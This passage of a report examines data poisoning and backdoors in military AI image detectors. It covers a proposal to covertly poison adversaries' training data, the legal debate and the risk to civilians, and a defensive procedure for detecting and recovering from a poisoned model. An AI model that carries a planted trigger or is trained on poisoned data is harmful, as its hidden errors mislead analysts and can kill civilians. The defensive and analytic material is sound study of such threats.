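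Planting bad data is also much easier than getting a particular result from it. Thousands of people could put a misleading ship photograph online, but few could ensure that a navy trained its detector on the photograph, that the detector learned the intended mistake, and that it then encountered the right trigger at sea. If each step had a 30 percent chance of success, the plan would have a 2.7 percent chance (0.3³). A patient state could make many attempts, but each would add to the risk of discovery.

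### The proposal to poison adversaries' AI

Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, wants the United States to exploit these weaknesses itself. In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), published by the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at the West Point military academy, he argues that China and Russia increasingly rely on AI for reconnaissance and targeting. Corrupting their training data before a war could make their drones misidentify American vehicles. This would cost the United States little, but finding and repairing the damage would be expensive for the other side. Even a suspicion of poisoning might make commanders distrust their AI and return to slower human decisions.

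Conti proposes carrying this out as covert action under Title 50 of the US Code. The law covers operations meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without openly acknowledging the American role. The president must approve each one in a formal finding, and the government must notify Congress. Conti thinks intelligence agencies could lead such operations with technical help from the Pentagon.

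Conti considers using a compromised engineer on the other side the hardest and riskiest way to deliver an attack, but also the most likely to succeed. That fits the experiments, in which attackers who controlled training usually did best. Conti sees an opportunity in the fact that more than 90 percent of Chinese AI doctoral students who come to the United States stay there. But this seems to be evidence against such an opportunity, because people who stay in America are not working in Chinese military laboratories.

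Conti accepts that poisoning would make enemy AI more likely to make mistakes but wouldn't guarantee them. This limit is sensible, but it leaves a commander with little to plan around. Commanders would still have to camouflage their tanks, for example, because they couldn't be sure that enemy drones would overlook them.

### Civilian harm, retaliation and loss of control

The most serious objection is that poisoned data may spread beyond the attacker's target, as Samuel White, a legal researcher at the National University of Singapore, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026). Armies, companies and aid organisations share and reuse datasets, and engineers may be unable to remove the effects once a model has trained on the poisoned data. If an agency corrupted public aerial photographs to mislead a Chinese vehicle detector, an aid organisation might use the same photographs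 to train a tool for finding passable roads.

Sam Bresnick and Emelia Probasco (2026) warn in *The Data Is the Target*, published in Lawfare in November, that corrupting data as a military strategy could have profound consequences for civilian uses of data. They note that the United States, Russia, China and Israel are all adopting AI to support military decisions, and that Iran has reportedly used commercial models to find and target American bases. Poisoning the training data of such a commercial model would affect everyone who uses it, including people in the attacker's own country.

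Misidentification can also kill civilians. Poisoning that blurs the difference between armoured vehicles and lorries could make a drone fly past an American armoured vehicle, but it could also make the drone attack a lorry. Conti suggests triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations, but this may not be enough. In the umbrella test by Zhao and colleagues, the backdoor sometimes activated in scenes that did not meet the attacker's conditions. Those researchers could test their own model, whereas an intelligence agency would usually have to guess how the poisoning had affected an enemy's model.

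An adversary might also keep using a poisoned system. Conti counts this as a benefit because the system would perform worse, but an army with less accurate targeting may kill more civilians. If the adversary discovered the poisoning, it could blame the United States, and outsiders would struggle to tell which errors came from the poisoning and which from a bad model.

Retaliation is another risk, and Conti concedes that the United States is particularly vulnerable because its military uses open, commercial and foreign data. In response, Conti proposes building defences alongside the offensive programme. Rivals may poison American data whether or not the United States poisons theirs, so retaliation is a weaker argument against the proposal than the harm to civilians.

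### What international law allows

In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen consider whether the United States could lawfully sabotage the data behind China's AI research. They conclude that poisoning the data would be unlikely to count as a use of force, which the UN Charter generally prohibits. It could still break the rule against intervening in another state's affairs if it was coercive and concerned matters that international law leaves to that state. Much would depend on the intended result, so an operation meant to slow a research project might be lawful while one that used corrupted data to dictate a government's decisions might not be. Corn and Jensen say they are not recommending such operations.

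During a war, the main question is whether poisoning counts as an "attack", because an attacker must distinguish soldiers from civilians and take precautions to limit civilian harm. Kwik proposes to decide this by what the poisoner intends or can reasonably foresee. Making an enemy drone fire on its own side would be an attack, and making it fire on civilians could be a war crime. Making it miss the poisoner's troops would usually not be an attack. Kwik considers backdoors the kind of poisoning most likely to qualify, because the poisoner can choose when and where the error happens. General damage to a model that the enemy may use months later is less likely to qualify.

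Under this approach, the less an agency can predict its poison's effects, the less likely the operation is to count legally as an attack, even though unpredictable poison may be more dangerous to civilians. Kwik notes that the poisoner might still breach a wider duty to take constant care of the civilian population.

It is also unclear whether fooling a machine can be perfidy, which means betraying an enemy's trust by falsely claiming legal protection. Suppose poisoned software labels soldiers as Red Cross staff and a drone spares them. Kwik leans towards thinking this is not perfidy, because a machine has no trust to betray. The case for perfidy is stronger if a human operator sees the label and cancels the strike.

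White thinks the larger gap is in peacetime, when most poisoning would take place. The law of war does not apply to an act committed before the war began, even if the damage appears during the fighting. White wants lawyers to consider the Martens Clause, a long-standing treaty provision under which principles of humanity still protect people in cases that treaties do not cover. White acknowledges that the orthodox view limits the clause to armed conflict and that the clause would not provide precise rules.

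The army that uses a poisoned system also has duties. Emily Bobenrieth, a US Army lawyer, summarises an expert panel's discussion in the Lieber Institute's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025). The panel concluded that commanders must watch for signs of unintended behaviour in an AI system, including behaviour caused by poisoning, and decide whether they can still use the system lawfully. Kwik would limit the army's responsibility to tampering it could have foreseen and identified. Under that test, a commander who approved a model trained on unchecked data would be easier to blame than one whose staff took every reasonable precaution but missed a well-hidden backdoor.

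## What to do when a model or an image is suspect

Suspicion of tampering often begins when two pieces of evidence disagree. Suppose an agency's satellite photographs a foreign airfield at 9 a.m. and its detector reports no aircraft. That evening an outside source sends a satellite picture, supposedly taken the same day, showing six bombers parked there.

There are five likely explanations:

- The detector learned from poisoned data to miss the bombers, which were there at 9 a.m.
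- The bombers carried a pattern that makes an untampered detector miss them, which is evasion.
- The detector made an honest error, perhaps because of haze or an unfamiliar type of aircraft.
- Someone added the bombers to the outside picture, which is a composite.
- The bombers landed after 9 a.m., so both pictures are right.

### Separating the explanations

The best first test is to open the agency's own 9 a.m. picture, which takes an analyst a few minutes and separates six of the ten possible pairs of explanations. If the bombers are visible, the detector missed them because of poisoning, evasion or ordinary error. If the parking area is empty, the detector was right, and the outside picture is a composite or shows a real change. The table gives an easy test for each of the other four pairs.

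| Pair | Test | Result that favours the first | Result that favours the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite or real change | Ask the satellite operator for the original file and its exact time | The original shows no bombers, or there is no original | The original shows bombers after 9 a.m. |
| Poisoning or evasion | Run a second detector trained on separate data | It finds the bombers | It misses them too |
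| Poisoning or honest error | Mask nearby objects one at a time and rerun the detector | The detector finds the bombers once a certain object is gone | It still misses them |
| Evasion or honest error | Run the detector on older pictures of the same type of bomber | It normally finds them | It often misses them |

None of these results is conclusive, because two detectors that started from the same published model may share a backdoor, and a pattern designed to fool one detector may not fool another. An earlier version of the suspect detector, trained before the doubtful data arrived, is a useful extra check on evasion. A pattern designed to fool the current version would probably fool the earlier one too, but the earlier one would not contain a backdoor planted through that data.

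Masking objects also won't reveal poisoning that taught the detector the wrong label for this type of bomber. An engineer would have to check the training labels to uncover that. If the detector does find the bombers again after an object is masked, the cause may be an accidental shortcut rather than a planted trigger.

### Counting a shared source once

Suppose the 9 a.m. picture shows an empty parking area and the satellite operator has not replied. The analyst has to judge whether bombers landed later that day, and the outside picture is the only new evidence. Before it arrived, the analyst put the chance at 20 percent, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The analyst also judges that such a picture is six times likelier to turn up if the bombers landed than if they did not. The new odds are

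0.25 × 6 = 1.5

and the chance is 1.5 ÷ 2.5, or 60 percent.

The analyst then runs another program on the outside picture, and it also finds six bombers. It is tempting to multiply by six again:

0.25 × 6 × 6 = 9

which would make the chance 9 ÷ 10, or 90 percent. But both programs would find the bombers in a good composite, just as they would in a genuine picture. Their agreement is about equally likely in either case, so the second multiplier should be 1, and the chance stays at 60 percent.

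The second program does help answer a narrower question, whether the picture contains bombers or only shadows that look like them. Suppose the source's picture would show bombers 60 percent of the time if they had landed and 10 percent of the time if they had not, which gives the same ratio of six. Suppose also that each program identifies a picture's contents correctly 95 percent of the time, and that their errors are unrelated. A report of bombers from one program would then raise the chance that they had landed from 20 to 51 percent, and a matching report from the second would raise it to 59. Matching reports from a hundred more programs could not raise it above 60, because none of them tests whether the scene is real.

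Evidence from a different source can raise the odds. If a radar satellite finds aircraft-sized objects at the airfield, and that result is four times as likely if the bombers landed as if they didn't, the odds that they landed rise from 1.5 to 6 (1.5 × 4), or an 86 percent chance. The analyst should use a smaller multiplier if the airfield is known for good decoys, because they might fool both satellites.

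Text can also share a source with a picture. An analyst who has the outside picture, a news story about it and a language model's summary of that story has only one piece of evidence about the airfield.

### Reporting the judgment

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the American intelligence agencies and sets standards for their reports. Its Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), assigns standard terms to ranges of probability. A 60 percent chance is "likely" and a 90 percent chance is "very likely", so the counting error would put the wrong term in the report.

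The directive also tells analysts to consider whether a source may be part of a deception, to assess plausible alternatives and to identify what would change their judgment. It forbids putting a level of confidence and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. In the airfield case, analysts could write that bombers probably landed during the day, then explain in a separate sentence that their confidence is low because the judgment depends on one unverified picture. They should also mention that the picture may be a composite and that the operator's reply could settle the matter.

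Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, tells analysts to cite the most original source they can use and to identify, in their summary of the evidence, which sources are "meaningfully corroborative or conflicting". The directive does not define "meaningfully", but agreement between two programs that read the same picture should not count as corroboration that the bombers were there.

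Neither directive mentions AI, but a newer standard, 206-01, revised in December 2024, includes instructions for citing classification models and generative AI, as Federal News Network reported. Pangea Research, which writes for open-source investigators, explains that the standard treats an AI tool as a source whose reliability the reader has to be able to judge. For an object detector, this means describing its training data, its accuracy and the threshold the analyst used. If a picture came through a reseller, the citation should also name the original owner and describe any changes to the picture.

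The standard covers public and commercial information, so it would apply to the outside picture if a commercial satellite took it. It is less clear whether it would apply to a detector that ran on the agency's own secret imagery.

### Responding to suspected poisoning

Suppose instead that the analyst opens the 9 a.m. picture and sees six bombers that the first detector missed. A second detector finds them, and the first finds them too once an engineer masks a row of fuel trucks beside them. Poisoning is now a serious possibility. The agency should act before it knows whether the fault is deliberate, because a shortcut the model learned by accident would also make it miss the bombers.

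1. Preserve the evidence. Engineers copy the model's weights, the training program, the settings, the logs and the 9 a.m. picture to storage that the people who built the model cannot change. They do this first because retraining could overwrite the evidence, and because an insider who planted the backdoor may still have access.

2. Restrict the model. Switching it off completely could leave nobody watching. If the detector screens 2,000 scenes a day and a person needs five minutes for each, replacing it would take 21 analysts working eight hours. If only 40 of the scenes show airfields, one analyst could check those in under half a day. The agency could run a second detector on the rest, since the backdoor may affect more than bombers.

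3. Return to an earlier version. Engineers run stored versions on the 9 a.m. picture to find the last one that detects the bombers. If there are 16 versions and the newest is faulty, they can find the first faulty one in four tests by starting in the middle and halving the range each time. This works if every version after the first faulty one has the same fault. The older model may be worse at recognising recent aircraft, so analysts need to know its limits.

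4. Trace the suspect data. If version 9 finds the bombers and version 10 does not, engineers look at what changed between them, which could be the data, the starting weights or the training program. If they suspect one delivery of labelled pictures, they should withdraw all of it. Removing only the pictures that look wrong is risky, because the poison that remains may be enough. Engineers also have to check other models built on version 10 or a later one, because NSA warns that these can inherit the problem.

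5. Retrain the model. Engineers start from weights that predate the suspect change and then test the result on the 9 a.m. picture and on others with similar trucks. Repairing the faulty model might be quicker but, as Reese and colleagues found, could leave part of the backdoor in place. Someone also has to close the route by which the poison entered, or the next delivery may contain more.

6. Correct the reports. This is probably the hardest step, because a missed bomber leaves no detection for a report to cite. A report that no bombers had visited the airfield since March might depend entirely on the faulty detector without mentioning it. Engineers can run the retrained model on every archived picture that the faulty versions processed and give analysts the differences to check. The agency then sends corrections to everyone who received an affected report. It should also remove the false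 observations from its training data.

### Records needed beforehand

An agency can't create most of the necessary records after the event. The log for the last step is the easiest to neglect, because it has to include every picture in which the detector found nothing. At one kilobyte per entry, logging a million pictures a day would take only 365 gigabytes a year, although the agency also has to keep the pictures.

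The most relevant rule is Directive 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It requires agencies to track each model's provenance throughout its life, enter the model in a registry, audit it and have a process for responding to unexpected or inaccurate output. A federal law, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*, also requires guidelines for tracking other systems affected when an agency retrains or retires a model.

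| Step | Record needed | Closest rule or advice in these documents |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve | The hash, settings and dates of use of each version | Directive 505 on provenance and the registry |
| Restrict | Every system and agency that uses the model | The federal law on tracking dependent systems |
| Return | Working copies of earlier versions | None |
| Trace | The data behind each version, with suppliers and labellers | NSA's advice on signed ledgers and on tracking the data behind related models |
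| Retrain | A trusted starting model and the training program | The federal law on when to retrain, but only "based on performance" |
| Correct | Every picture processed, the evidence behind each report, and its recipients | Directive 505 on tracing output to data, and Directive 206 on citing sources |

Engineers also need permission to investigate. Under Directive 505, staff may use "malicious techniques" against an agency's AI only if its chief AI officer has approved them in advance. Searching for a working trigger would probably count as one, so an agency should arrange the approval before an emergency.

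### Gaps in the rules

These documents contain no instruction for agencies to find and correct reports that relied on a compromised model. Directive 203 requires a new report to explain how its main judgments differ from earlier ones, but if nobody writes a new report on the airfield, the old one can remain uncorrected. Agencies may have internal or classified procedures for withdrawing reports, but those would be hard to apply if the reports did not record which version of the detector the analysts used.

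Directive 206 helps with finished assessments, because it requires agencies to keep them with their sources. It does not cover an alert that goes straight from a detector to a military command. When sources can change or disappear, as web pages and chat transcripts do, agencies must usually keep a record of them for at least one year. If an agency discovered a backdoor after two years, it might no longer have some of the material it needed to check.

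The rules on monitoring depend on a visible change in performance, so they would also miss many backdoors. The law calls for conditions under which an agency should retrain or retire a model because of its performance, and Directive 505 requires tests for "unexpected performance shifts". The law also requires guidelines on when to test models for vulnerability to deliberate attacks, which is more useful here, but it does not specify what should happen if a model fails.

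In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced an earlier memorandum that much of Directive 505's risk management depends on. The directive also rests on laws that the new memorandum can't repeal, so it is unclear how much of the directive still applies. The new memorandum defines "AI incident response" broadly enough to include recovery from an adversary's attack, but its public text doesn't use the term again. NSA's advice on data security similarly lists incident response planning as a task without explaining how to do it.

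More detailed instructions may exist or be on the way. The memorandum called for a classified annex within 90 days and, within 120 days, a joint strategy on AI risk and standard methods for testing models. Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) had reported in March that ODNI was also developing its own policy framework and standards.

These instructions are becoming more important because agencies are under orders to share more of their AI. A law passed in December 2025 requires them to promote sharing of custom models and weights, and the June memorandum orders joint exchanges of data and models. Sharing saves money and gives smaller agencies better tools, but it could put one poisoned detector into several agencies at once. Directive 505 requires an agency to notify the intelligence community's chief AI officer as soon as practicable of an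 unexpected change that could seriously affect another agency's work. Suddenly withdrawing a shared detector would probably qualify, but suspecting that it was poisoned might not.

An agency could test its readiness without waiting for new rules. It could pick a detector version from last year, pretend it was poisoned, and ask staff to list every report that relied on it, including reports that relied on the detector finding nothing. If staff could not produce the list within a few days, the agency would know which records to start keeping.
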